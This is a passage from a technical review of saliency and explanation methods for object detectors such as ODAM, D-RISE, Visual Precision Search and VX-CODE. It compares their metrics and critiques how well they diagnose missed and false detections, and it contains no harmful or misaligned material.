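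This explanation is plausible, but the scores before and after training come from two different detectors. ODAM-Train may have made FCOS rely less on context, in which case a map without context would be correct. Or it may have removed context from the gradients at one layer while the detector still used context through earlier layers. Hiding an object's surroundings and comparing how much each detector's confidence falls would help distinguish these cases. In either case, the new maps explain the retrained detector, so an engineer can't use them to investigate a model already in service.

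*Gradient-Based Instance-Specific Visual Explanations for Object Specification and Object Discrimination*, the journal version of the paper by Zhao, Hsiao and Chan, has two aims. Object specification means showing which features led to the label, and object discrimination means showing which object the detector found. There is a trade-off between them because context can help with specification but blurs discrimination.

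Zhao and Chan also used the maps to improve non-maximum suppression in crowds. Their version, ODAM-NMS, looks at the correlation between two boxes' maps as well as their IoU, and makes two exceptions to the usual rule:

- If the IoU is at least 0.5 but the correlation is 0.2 or less, keep both boxes.
- If the IoU is below 0.5 but the correlation exceeds 0.8, delete the lower-scoring box.

With FCOS on CrowdHuman, this raised average precision from 87.8 to 89.3. The detector also found 75.1% of the people whose boxes overlap another person's with an IoU above 0.5, up from 61.6%. Retraining alone reached 65.3%, so most of the gain came from the maps. The whole process took 0.178 seconds per image instead of 0.114. With Faster R-CNN, the share of overlapping people found rose less, from 64.2% to 68.2%.

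Without the retraining, ODAM-NMS with the same limits let through so many false detections that FCOS's miss rate, which also penalises false detections, rose from 45.5 to 54.0. After retraining, it was 44.5. The maps evidently contain information about which person a box belongs to that the box coordinates lack. This is stronger evidence of object discrimination than a pointing game score, because the maps improved the detector's output. It does not test whether the maps show what the detector used to recognise a person.

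### Detectors that produce their own maps

Two papers from 2026 take the explanation directly from the detector's ordinary run, without gradients or masks. Both argue that a map computed afterwards by a separate procedure may not reflect how the detector reached its output.

EIVE uses the attention weights of DETR-type detectors. For a chosen object, it finds the last-layer decoder query with the highest product of class probability and IoU, and follows that query through the decoder's six layers. It then combines the six attention maps, giving more weight to layers whose predictions were already close to the target. This favours regions that receive attention in every layer. With two equally weighted layers, a region with 0.8 in both keeps 0.8, while one with 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.36 instead of the ordinary average of 0.45.

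Xiang and colleagues compared EIVE with other methods on five detectors, counting only correct detections. The table shows the results for Deformable DETR, which attends to a few sampled points in feature maps of several sizes. VPS, a 2025 method, searches for the most important of 50 image regions.

| Method (Deformable DETR, COCO, 2026) | Pointing game | Heat inside the box | Deletion, class (lower is better) | Insertion, class (higher is better) | Time per object |
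|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.751 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.273 | 0.23 s |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | 0.690 | 0.101 | 0.320 | 0.270 | 42 s |
| VPS | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.314 | 0.310 | 111 s |
| EIVE | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.321 | 0.387 | 0.08 s |

EIVE had the best insertion score for the class on three of the five detectors, but the best deletion score on only one, the original DETR. Xiang and colleagues suggest that masking methods do well on deletion because their maps are broader, so deletion removes the object and its context together. That may be right, but if removing the context hurts the detection, the detector was also using the context.

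ODAM was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Xiang and colleagues applied it to the last stage of the backbone. There, 30% of its heat fell inside the box, compared with 73% on FCOS's feature pyramid. The detectors also differ, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole gap.

EIVE's own localisation scores need some caution. Its last step multiplies two averages, one that keeps every layer's attention and one that favours agreement, and takes the square root. The result should usually fall between the two, yet the share of heat inside the box was 0.916, against 0.742 and 0.806 for the separate averages. The formula also adds a small constant before taking the root. If the attention values are much smaller than that constant, the root has almost no effect and the multiplication sharpens the contrast, much as merging did in D-CLOSE. The order of the pixels would stay the same,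 so the tidier map would be no more faithful.

Attention weights also don't show what an output depended on, even though they come from inside the network. They determine how much of each position's feature vector a query receives. A position can have a high weight but a vector that barely affects the output, and that vector may already contain information from elsewhere in the image. Zhao and Chan made a similar point about DETR in 2023. In their example of a remote control on a bed, the encoder's attention spread over the bedding, while ODAM showed that the class score used less of it. For a zebra, the decoder's attention covered all the extremities, and only the gradient could separate the parts that determined the right edge of the box from those that determined the bottom edge. EIVE can't separate them either, because it produces one map for the whole detection.

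Xiang and colleagues also used the annotated boxes to train attention to stay on or near the object. With Deformable DETR on COCO, at the larger of two image sizes, average precision rose from 38.2 to 39.6, the heat inside the box from 0.795 to 0.938 and insertion from 0.327 to 0.357. They report no deletion scores for this experiment. This training improved insertion, unlike ODAM-Train, so separating objects need not make a map less faithful by that measure. But because the training penalised attention away from the object, the localisation score now partly measures whether the training worked.

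PIEDet changes how the detector classifies. Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, gave a detector modelled on YOLOv8 a prototype for each class, which is a learned vector that represents the typical features of, say, a bicycle. At every position, the detector compares the local feature vector z with the class prototype p:

class score = sigmoid(z · p + b)

Here b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid maps the result to a number from 0 to 1. The explanation is the map of these scores, averaged over the detector's three grids. Small, medium and large objects have separate sets of prototypes. During training, one penalty keeps the prototypes of different classes distinct, and another pushes scores up inside the annotated boxes of a class and down outside them.

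This improved detection in poor visibility. On ExDark, a dataset of low-light photographs, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 64.4 for YOLOv8 to 69.1 for PIEDet. It rose from 58.9 to 63.7 on photographs with artificial fog, and from 62.3 to 66.3 on the same dataset without the added fog. PIEDet also ran slightly faster than YOLOv8.

PIEDet's explanations are no more faithful than ODAM's. On ExDark, ODAM had the better insertion score (0.191 against 0.162) and deletion score (0.357 against 0.379). PIEDet was slightly ahead on insertion on the two hazy datasets, but ODAM had better deletion scores on all three datasets. PIEDet's main advantage is that it uses less memory. It needed about 1 gigabyte for the maps on ExDark, while ODAM needed more than 9 because it has to store the values needed to calculate gradients.

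PIEDet's "prototype" scoring formula is also less new than it sounds, because YOLOX already scores classes in much the same way. PIEDet's map is similar in kind to a Grad-CAM map from YOLOX's last layer, though training makes it tidier. The map is class-specific, so two bicycles share one map. It shows where the detector scores "bicycle" highly, but not which pixels produced those scores.

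## Explaining objects the detector missed

When a detector misses an object, there is no detection to explain, so someone has to supply the box and label, usually from human annotations. The saliency map then shows which regions would support that box if the detector had drawn it. That is different from showing why the detector missed the object. For example, every part of a backpack may be clearly visible and support the detection, while something else in the image or a later step in the detector keeps the backpack out of the output.

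Because someone has to supply the box, this kind of explanation also works only after somebody has noticed the miss. When a deployed detector fails to find a pedestrian, nothing in its output indicates the failure.

### Five ways to lose an object

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces missed objects to the stage of the detector that failed. It studies two anchor-based detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and distinguishes five mechanisms by which they miss objects. The last column of the table is an inference from D-RISE's similarity score, since the study did not involve saliency maps.

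| Mechanism | What happens in the detector | What a D-RISE map would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal | No proposal overlaps the object enough | Very little, or a neighbour whose box overlaps the target |
| Displaced box | A proposal fits, but the detector's correction moves it off the object | The object, perhaps with a dark patch on whatever pulls the box away |
| Wrong class | A box fits, but only a wrong class passes the confidence threshold | Parts typical of the right class, with dark patches on misleading ones |
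| Background | A box fits, but no class passes the threshold | Whatever weak evidence there is |
| Suppression | Non-maximum suppression deletes a correct box because a badly placed one scores higher | The object, much as for a successful detection |

An engineer with access to the detector's intermediate boxes can identify why it missed an object without a saliency map. The engineer first checks whether any corrected box fits the object. If one does, its class scores show whether the detector suppressed it, gave it the wrong class or labelled it background. If none does, the original proposals show whether the detector had a good box and moved it, or never had one. A one-stage detector is much less likely to lack a good box from the start. For a 640 × 480 pixel image, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 proposals in the two-stage Faster R-CNN and 163,206 anchors in the one-stage RetinaNet.

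A detector's final output is a poor guide to why it missed an object. TIDE, an older tool, sorts errors using only this output, and counts a localisation error when a box of the right class overlaps the object poorly. Miller and colleagues found that most of these errors came from the classifier rather than the part that positions the box. Presumably a better box existed, but its class score was too low.

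A saliency map can mislead in a similar way when non-maximum suppression deletes a correct box. Suppose a detector produces a correct box for a missed person, which would score 0.60 against the target in D-RISE. A neighbour's box scores only 0.36 against the target but has a higher confidence, so non-maximum suppression deletes the correct box. D-RISE can use the boxes from before this step, but with a commercial service it can use only the final output.

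| Visible under the mask | Best score before suppression | Best score in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Both people | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Missed person only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neighbour only | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, showing the missed person raises the average score by 0.42 before suppression and by 0.30 in the final output. Showing the neighbour raises it by 0.18 and 0.06 respectively. Both maps are therefore bright on the missed person and fainter on the neighbour, and neither reveals the suppression. The first two rows of the last column do reveal it, because they show that the missed person is detected when the neighbour is hidden. D-RISE collects this information but loses it by averaging over the masks.

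### The backpack straps

Petsiuk and colleagues used D-RISE on a photograph in which the detector had missed a backpack. They gave D-RISE the annotated box, and the resulting map was bright on the straps. They suggest that when a map highlights clear parts of the object, the detector still responds to those features as distinctive, so the failure probably came later, for example in non-maximum suppression. They take an empty map as a sign that the detector never learned the necessary features.

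The map is good evidence that the straps counted in favour of a backpack, but much weaker evidence that the detector found the backpack and then dropped it, because a map does not show how strong the support was. Suppose hiding the straps lowers the best score from 0.90 to 0.18 in one image and from 0.10 to 0.02 in another. If every other score in the first image is also nine times its counterpart in the second, the two maps look identical after rescaling. Yet the detector had an almost perfect box in the first image and dropped it, while in the second it never had close to enough evidence. Reporting the best score for the unmasked image would separate the two cases and takes only one more run of the detector.

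An empty map has several possible causes besides missing features. The object may be too small for the grid of masks. A score already near zero in the full image may stay there whichever half of the image a mask hides. With Faster R-CNN, the first stage may have failed to propose a box for the object in this picture. Petsiuk and colleagues also made the backpack map with their finer grid, so speckle could easily hide faint evidence. The share of other backpacks the detector finds is better evidence of whether it has learned to recognise them than one map is.

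### Starting a gradient from a rejected box

Most detectors score many boxes that they later reject, and each of those scores has a gradient. Petsiuk and colleagues' objection that gradient methods have no starting point for a missed object therefore holds only for the detector's final output.

*DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, uses such a box. For a missed motorcycle, it took a corrected anchor close to the annotated position and computed a gradient map for its "motorcycle" score. The score was 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5, and the map highlighted the tank, the right throttle and some other surfaces. If no other box fitted better, this was a background miss in the scheme of Miller and colleagues. That diagnosis is based on the score, and the map only shows which parts contributed to it.

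A starting point is easy to find in a detector with dense anchors. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage may have discarded every proposal near the object, but an engineer could start from the objectness score of a discarded anchor or pass the annotated box to the second stage as a proposal. The papers on G-CAME and ODSmoothGrad cover only existing detections, but extending the RetinaNet version of ODSmoothGrad to rejected anchors should not be difficult.

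A more serious limitation is that a gradient describes how the detector's output responds to small changes in the image where it missed the object. Detecting the object may require a large change, such as removing an entire neighbouring object, and the gradient may not point towards that change.

### Searching for the regions that bring an object back

Chen, Liang and colleagues make large changes on purpose in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024). Their method, revised in 2025, is the VPS from the comparison with EIVE. It looks for a small part of the image that is enough for the detector to find the object, and whose removal makes the detector lose it.

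The target is the annotated box and its class. For any set of regions S, let g(S) be the best match the detector produces when only S is visible:

g(S) = max over all boxes of (IoU with the target × confidence in the target's class)

Visual Precision Search combines two scores, where V is the set of all regions and V \ S is everything outside S:

- Clue score: g(S). This is high if the detector finds the object from S alone.
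- Collaboration score: 1 − g(V \ S). This is high if the detector cannot find the object without S.

The search then runs as follows:

1. Divide the image into about 100 superpixels.
2. Start with an empty set. For each superpixel, calculate the sum F of the two scores that would result from adding it.
3. Add the superpixel with the highest F.
4. Repeat with the remaining superpixels until all of them are in order.
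5. Give the first superpixel the highest value in the map. Each later one gets the value of its predecessor minus the absolute change in F that it caused.

This is a greedy search, which makes the best choice at each step and never revises it. The function g includes boxes below the confidence threshold. This is needed for missed objects because g would otherwise be zero for most sets of regions, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them. Using the confidence itself also avoids a weakness of D-RISE's class term, which compares only the proportions of the class scores.

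A detector might miss a dog in an image made up of three regions: the dog's head, its body and a distracting background. The full image gives g = 0.20. Removing the background raises g to 0.45, which is enough for a detection if the confidence threshold is, say, 0.4.

| Regions shown | Clue score | Collaboration score | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Head | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
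| Body | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Background | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Head and body | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Head and background | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| All three | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The search picks the head first, then the body, and the background last. The collaboration score helps keep the background last by lowering its F, because hiding the background improves the match in the rest of the image.

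The order is sensible, but the values in the map are harder to interpret. After rescaling, the head gets 1, the body 0.42 and the background 0. The body gets a much lower value than the head because adding the body raised F so much, even though the detector needs both. Because step 5 uses absolute changes, the background gets the same value whether adding it raises or lowers F by 0.25. Anyone looking for a distracting region therefore needs the curve of g as well as the heat map.

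*BSED* (2023) produces a signed map based on Shapley values, which average a pixel's effect over different combinations of the other pixels and can be positive or negative. The map can directly distinguish an overall lack of support for a detection from a particular region that hinders it. More training examples of the object might fix the first problem, while varying the object's surroundings might help with the second.

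### How often the search succeeds

To compare methods on failures, Chen and colleagues introduced the explaining success rate:

explaining success rate = failures that become correct detections when only a limited region is visible / all failures tested

The map determines which regions to show first. A detection is correct if its IoU with the annotated box exceeds 0.5 and its confidence in the right class is above the detector's usual threshold.

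The tests on missed objects used Grounding DINO, a transformer detector that takes an image and a text prompt and looks for the objects the prompt names. One test set came from COCO. The other consisted of 534 missed objects from rare categories of LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 categories. A category counts as rare if it appears in at most ten images.

| Method (Grounding DINO, missed objects, 2024) | Success rate, COCO | Insertion, COCO | Success rate, LVIS rare | Insertion, LVIS rare |
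|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 16.4% | 0.076 | 5.4% | 0.029 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 16.4% | 0.067 | 5.2% | 0.029 |
| ODAM | 13.8% | 0.075 | 4.7% | 0.028 |
| D-HSIC | 13.6% | 0.110 | 13.5% | 0.052 |
| D-RISE | 26.9% | 0.154 | 18.7% | 0.070 |
| Visual Precision Search | 41.3% | 0.210 | 30.2% | 0.116 |

On LVIS, these rates correspond to 161 recovered objects for Visual Precision Search, 100 for D-RISE, 29 for Grad-CAM and 25 for ODAM. All the gradient methods produced maps for missed objects, so the claim that they have no starting point is wrong in practice. But the maps did little to help recover the objects.

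Grounding DINO is part of the reason. Chen and colleagues argue that it mixes text and image features, which makes gradients with respect to the image less informative, and ODAM also did poorly on objects that Grounding DINO had detected. Missed objects seem harder still, since ODAM's insertion score was 70% of D-RISE's for correct COCO detections and only 48% for missed objects. Gradient-based methods might do better on missed objects with a convolutional detector such as FCOS, but this experiment did not include one.

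The comparison also lacks a random ordering as a baseline for the success rates. Hiding random parts of an image will sometimes remove a distraction and let the detector find an object it had missed. Grad-CAM recovered more COCO objects than D-HSIC although its insertion score was clearly lower, so some of the successes at the bottom of the table may be luck. If a random ordering recovered 15% of the objects, Grad-CAM's 16.4% would be barely better than chance, while the 41.3% for Visual Precision Search would still be well above it.

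### Fewer detector runs with PhaseWin

Visual Precision Search is slow because it scores every remaining region again after each choice. With 100 regions, it scores 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 combinations. Each combination needs two detector runs, one with the chosen regions visible and one with them hidden, for a total of 10,100 runs. That is about twice as many as D-RISE needs with 5,000 masks, and it covers only one object.

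*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by skipping most of the repeated scoring. PhaseWin scores all remaining regions once, accepts the best and compares the other regions' gains in F with that region's gain. It discards regions whose gain is a very small fraction of the best and postpones those with intermediate gains. It then rechecks only the most promising regions, in a window of 32 when the image has 100 regions. When the gains drop sharply, it scores all the remaining regions again and starts a new phase.

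| Method (Grounding DINO, missed objects, 2025) | Success rate, COCO | Detector runs, COCO | Success rate, LVIS rare | Detector runs, LVIS rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 26.9% | 5,000 | 18.7% | 5,000 |
| Visual Precision Search, 100 regions | 41.3% | 10,100 | 30.2% | 10,100 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 44.4% | 2,160 | 24.7% | 1,509 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 33.8% | 428 | 17.0% | 348 |

On COCO, PhaseWin recovered slightly more objects than the full search with about a fifth of the runs. Even when limited to 50 regions, it beat D-RISE with less than a tenth as many runs. It did worse on the rare LVIS categories, where the 50-region version fell slightly below D-RISE. Rare objects start with weaker scores, so the first scan may not reliably show which regions are worth keeping.

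PhaseWin can beat the full greedy search it approximates because a greedy search can make a poor early choice, and PhaseWin sometimes postpones a region that the greedy search would take immediately. The full search also lacks the mathematical guarantee that Chen and colleagues claimed for it. They argued that F has diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less the more regions are already visible. If a function has this property and never decreases, a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The first PhaseWin paper relied on the same idea.

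Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *PhaseWin* that F cannot have diminishing returns except in the trivial case where no region's effect depends on which others are visible. In the dog example, adding the head first raises F from 0.80 to 1.10, and adding it last, when the body and background are already visible, raises F from 0.90 to 1.20. The gain is 0.30 both times. These first and last gains are equal for every region, because the collaboration score makes the same comparison with the visible and hidden regions swapped. If gains could only shrink as regions were added, they would therefore have to stay constant, which is the trivial case. With real detectors, a region's effect does depend on the others. In the example, the body adds 0.15 on its own but 0.35 once the head is visible.

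The greedy search can still work well without the guarantee. Gu and colleagues explain its results by the insertion metric, on which any ordering that recovers the target early scores well, and this is also a reason to treat those results with caution.

### What a recovered object proves

Chen and colleagues calculate insertion with the clue score, so the area under the insertion curve is the average of g as regions appear. Visual Precision Search chooses each region partly to maximise g at that step. It therefore optimises nearly the same quantity the test measures, while D-RISE and the gradient methods do not. Deletion has the same problem with the collaboration score. In an experiment on correct COCO detections, insertion fell from 0.546 to 0.363, below D-RISE's 0.441, when the search used only the collaboration score.

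The success rate is not independent either, because it requires a high IoU and a high confidence, the two factors in g. The search's lead over D-RISE is therefore weak evidence that it explains more accurately how the detector processed the original image. The lack of independence does not matter to a user who wants to know whether any part of the image is enough to detect the object. A search is the right tool for that, since D-RISE is not designed to find the smallest sufficient region.

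If Grounding DINO misses a bear in a full photograph but detects it when given only part of the photograph, the model must have learned some features that distinguish bears. An empty D-RISE map for that bear therefore cannot mean that the features were missing. The search did not recover 58.7% of missed COCO objects, but this does not show that the model lacks features for them, because a different division of the image might have worked.

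The cause of the miss is harder to establish, because showing a few regions on a blank background removes other objects, hides the surroundings and creates new edges at the same time. A bear cut out along superpixel borders can have a sharp outline that was missing from the photograph, and some of the recovered detections may depend on that outline.

In one example, Chen and colleagues attribute a missed object to the influence of a corkboard in the scene. A more specific test would cover only the corkboard, using several plain textures in turn. If the detector finds the object each time, the corkboard probably contributed to the miss. The engineer could then compare the detector's raw boxes before and after the corkboard is covered. If a box was already well placed and its confidence rises above the threshold, that would mean the corkboard had interfered with classification, while a box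 that moves into place only after the change would point to localisation.

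## Explaining false, misplaced and mislabelled detections

An incorrect detection is easier to explain than a missed object because all the methods described so far can start from the detection itself and make a map without an annotated box. Whether the map identifies the cause of the error is harder to determine and depends partly on the kind of error.

To explain a box on background, which contains no object of any class, we need to find what gave the class its high score. For a misplaced box, which has the right label but fits the object poorly, we need to find what moved its edges. For a mislabelled box, which fits the object but has the wrong class, we need to explain both the score for the label the detector chose and the score for the label it should have chosen.

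A plausible cause for a wrong detection is easy to think of just by looking at the picture. *VISLIX* (2025), a framework for validating vision models, includes written explanations of this kind. In one, the cause of a false "person" is a wooden stick that somebody was holding, and in another it is a black and green life preserver. Either explanation could be right, but writing it down doesn't test it. Nor does a heat map test the cause if the reader has to supply it. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments in which the researchers created the cause themselves.

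### Dots on fire hydrants and stop signs

To test D-RISE in 2020, Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot at the top-left corner of the box around each fire hydrant in the COCO training images, and a yellow dot at the top-right corner of the box around each stop sign. They then trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.

On test images without dots, average precision fell by a relative 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, while the other categories were unaffected. The detector had evidently learned to use the dots, although it could still find most hydrants without them.

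Petsiuk and colleagues then placed dots in new positions and made D-RISE maps of the results:

- With the blue dot far enough from the hydrant, the detector could report a second hydrant on plain background. The map for this false detection highlighted the dot.
- The detector could also label the real hydrant a bottle.
- With the dot inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower than with the dot at the corner.
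- In a picture with a yellow dot, the detector found the real stop sign but also labelled a blue sign below it a stop sign. The map for the false detection highlighted the dot, while the map for the correct one did not.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary example because the cause is known. With an ordinary false hydrant detection, nobody knows what the detector used, so nobody can check whether a plausible map is right. The stop sign picture is especially convincing because both maps come from the same image with the same dot, and a method that only highlighted conspicuous spots would have marked the dot in both.

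It is less clear why the detector labelled the hydrant "bottle". In the text of the paper, Petsiuk and colleagues attribute the error to the top of the hydrant, which looks like a bottle top. In the figure caption, they instead use the maps to identify the dot as a reason for both errors. The two explanations are compatible, because a hydrant without a dot at its corner may have scored too low to beat "bottle". But the map could be interpreted in two ways even though the cause had been planted.

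The experiment also does not measure how often D-RISE finds the cause of a false detection. Petsiuk and colleagues show selected pictures and do not count the false hydrants whose maps peaked on the dot. They used one detector and one kind of bias, a small mark that a single masked cell can hide. It would be harder to show that a detector relied on open water or dim light, because every mask leaves about half of the water or the shadow visible.

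### A detection that needs two things

In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) trained a different detector, DETR, on images of seven object classes. In about 70% of the images, they placed a square just outside the upper-right corner of each object's box. The rest had no squares or annotations, so the training treated their objects as background. DETR's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 83.41 on test images with the square and 34.73 without it, a far stronger dependence on the square than YOLOv3's.

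The square was the same for all seven classes, so DETR must also have used the object itself to tell a dog from a bus. Yet in several examples, D-RISE and Grad-CAM++ highlighted only the square. Those maps correctly identified the planted square as a cause but missed the object's contribution.

Averaging over random masks can produce this result. Suppose a detector needs the marker and any one of four parts of the object, and each mask hides each of these five things with a probability of one half. Showing the marker raises the average score from 0 to 0.94. Showing one part of the object raises it only from 0.44 to 0.50, because another part is usually visible. The marker then looks 15 times as important as any single part of the object, although the detector needs both the marker and at least one part.

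Yamauchi and colleagues' method, VX-CODE, avoids this by adding patches to an empty image one at a time. At each step it chooses the patch that most improves D-RISE's similarity score, given the patches already visible. Once the marker is visible, adding part of the object raises the score a great deal, so the map includes both. For 50 aeroplanes, VX-CODE had an insertion score of 0.891, against 0.680 for D-RISE. But D-RISE did better on deletion, with 0.014 against 0.034 (lower is better), because removing the marker alone was enough to destroy the detection.

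### Subtracting one map from another

For a misplaced or mislabelled box, an engineer usually wants to know why the detector preferred its own answer to the right one. Petsiuk and colleagues address this with difference maps:

difference map = map for the predicted box and label − map for the true box and label

Positive values mark regions that support the prediction more than the ground truth, and negative values mark regions that support the ground truth more. D-RISE needs no extra detector runs for the subtraction.

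In one example, the detector's box around an umbrella extended too far, and the difference map highlighted the handle. The masks hid the handle in about half of the copies of the image, so the map is fairly direct evidence, and it suggests that the detector tended to return the long box when the handle was visible.

In another example, the detector labelled a television a microwave. The paper's text attributes this to the context around the television, but the figure caption suggests that the detector mistook the television's panel for a microwave's. The training set may need more televisions in kitchens if the context caused the error, or more televisions with visible controls if the panel did. Covering the panel in one copy of the image and replacing the surroundings in another would help decide between the two explanations.

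Difference maps also depend on how the two maps are scaled. Suppose the screen and the panel each add 0.4 to the "microwave" score, while the screen adds 0.2 and the panel 0.1 to the "television" score. Subtracting the television map from the microwave map gives 0.2 for the screen and 0.3 for the panel, so both seem to favour the wrong label, "microwave". If software first rescales each map to a maximum of 1, the differences become 0 for the screen and 0.5 for the panel, so only the panel seems to favour it.

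### Reproducing the error

VX-CODE explains the predicted detection without subtracting anything. In one example, DETR labelled a dog a bird, and VX-CODE highlighted the sky as well as the dog. In another, a box around a bicycle was too large, and VX-CODE highlighted the rider's face and legs. Yamauchi and colleagues also tested 200 errors of each kind, using insertion to measure how quickly the highlighted regions reproduce the wrong detection.

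| Method (DETR, COCO, 2024) | Wrong label: insertion | Wrong label: deletion | Misplaced box: insertion | Misplaced box: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.413 | 0.243 | 0.553 | 0.198 |
| D-RISE | 0.627 | 0.256 | 0.759 | 0.133 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.647 | 0.220 | 0.766 | 0.120 |
| VX-CODE, one patch at a time | 0.707 | 0.177 | 0.780 | 0.079 |

VX-CODE chooses patches using the score that the test measures, so its lead is unsurprising. The insertion scores for misplaced boxes are also hard to interpret, because a method can get part of the score without reproducing the error. If the correct box overlaps the misplaced one with an IoU of 0.4, a map that makes DETR predict the correct box still scores about 0.4.

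The dog and the sky together were enough to bring back the label "bird", but this does not show that the sky was necessary. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that DETR learned to associate sky with birds because training photographs of birds often include sky. This is plausible. Replacing the sky with grass in the same picture would test whether the sky mattered to this error.

### Average maps for a class

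A single map can't show whether an error belongs to a pattern. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore averaged the D-RISE maps of all detections of a class. They first cropped each map to the detected box and some of its surroundings, then resized it so that the boxes lined up. They used a COCO validation set of 40,000 images for YOLOv3 and one of 5,000 for Faster R-CNN, which is slower.

The average map for "person" is brightest on the upper body, while the average for "giraffe" is spread over the whole animal, with one faint giraffe facing left and another facing right. For some classes the average is relatively bright outside the box, which is how the tap above the sink was noticed. In the experiment with planted dots, the average maps for hydrants and stop signs had a bright spot at the corner where the dot was during training. An engineer who saw that spot could suspect a problem before the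 detector produced any false hydrant detections.

These patterns appear because taps and dots have a fixed position relative to the object. Context whose position varies tends to blur in the average. If half the dogs in a set of frisbee photographs are to the left of the frisbee and half to the right, the average will show only a faint glow on both sides.

Petsiuk and colleagues also sorted the individual maps into clusters, a technique that had exposed a watermark in another dataset when applied to an image classifier. They found no such flaw in COCO. One could also average the maps for correct and false detections separately. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) made this comparison for image classifiers, using synthetic images and X-rays. For a detector, a bright area only in the average for false detections would be a good place to start looking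 for a cause.

### Recovering the right label

For wrong labels, Chen and colleagues instead ran Visual Precision Search with the true label as its target. They tested it on objects that Grounding DINO had located with an IoU above 0.5 but mislabelled, and again measured the success rate, the share of errors corrected when only part of the image is visible.

| Method (Grounding DINO, mislabelled objects, 2024) | Success rate, COCO | Success rate, LVIS rare |
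|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.38% | 12.50% |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 33.51% | 11.84% |
| ODAM | 32.97% | 9.21% |
| D-HSIC | 34.59% | 16.45% |
| D-RISE | 50.26% | 28.95% |
| Visual Precision Search | 69.73% | 53.29% |

The LVIS test had 152 mislabelled objects. Visual Precision Search corrected 81 of them and D-RISE corrected 44. Every method did better on mislabelled objects than on missed objects from the same datasets. One likely reason is that the detector had already found a suitable box, so only the label had to change.

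The four weakest methods each corrected 33% to 38% of the COCO errors, which may again be no better than a random ordering. The leads of D-RISE and Visual Precision Search are more convincing, especially on LVIS.

A corrected label shows that part of the image was enough to produce the right answer, but not why the wrong label scored higher in the full image, because the search never targets the wrong label. Chen and colleagues conclude from their examples that the background around the objects interfered. An engineer could check this for one picture by changing only the background and tracking the scores of both labels.

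### Black ice, albatrosses and thyroid nodules

Field studies have no deliberately planted cause of error against which to check an explanation. In *On Thin Ice*, the 2025 study of harbour seals in drone photographs, Zhou and colleagues reviewed the false detections that Faster R-CNN made in 76 test images. One was a real seal that the annotators had missed. The others included four dark shapes at the edges of images, a dark shape in open water, a single box around two seals and several patches of black ice.

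The detector labelled a patch of black ice as a seal with a confidence of 0.58. LayerCAM, HiResCAM and LIME all highlighted the ice, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the detector relied on a superficial resemblance between seals and dark ice. The maps support the location, which the bounding box had already given, but they do not show whether the ice's darkness, outline or texture mattered.

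Zhou and colleagues also ran masking tests, on correctly detected seals, not on the ice. Covering parts of the seal with a plain background colour removed the detection in 97.33% of cases, random noise in 80.00%, and blurring in only 21.33%, so the detector apparently relies more on the seal's general shape than on its fine detail. In a separate test, covering parts of the seal in black removed the detection in 40 of the 76 images, so darkness alone is probably not enough to make the detector report a seal. A more direct test of what caused the false detection would be to brighten the black ice without changing its outline, and then to change the outline without brightening the ice.

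Part of the cause may be the training data. Before training, the team removed photographs that contained no seals on ice, so the detector may have seen too little empty black ice to learn to tell it from seals. A saliency map can't show what was missing from the training set. Zhou and colleagues recommend adding examples of black ice without seals, which is sensible, but the same remedy would have been clear from the list of false boxes alone.

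In the 2026 *Det-LIME* paper, Zhou, Johnston and Bent examined another black-ice error and found high values on dark, high-contrast textures inside the box. They also studied a YOLOv9 penguin detector, whose false detections included albatrosses and places where rock meets grass. But Det-LIME's formula largely ensures high values on the false object. The researchers ran no deletion or insertion test, and they say only that the map gives evidence of why the error "may have occurred".

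A map can still help tell two detections apart. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2023) shows an ultrasound image in which the detector drew two boxes but only the left one contained a nodule. D-RISE produced a separate map for each box, while the other methods highlighted both regions in one map. In a survey of 16 people, including three radiologists, D-RISE also received the highest ratings for false detections. Participants judged whether the explanations helped people understand the model's behaviour, but the survey did not test whether anyone could identify the cause of an error.

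### From the location to the feature

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that heat maps for detectors often just resemble the predicted box. Their method, L-CRP, is designed to show both what the detector recognised and where.

L-CRP starts from the class score of one box and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. A unit with a share of 6, whose inputs contributed 2 and 1, passes back 4 and 2. L-CRP can restrict this process to a single channel of a layer to produce a heat map for that channel. It also collects the pictures in which the channel mattered most, to show what the channel responds to.

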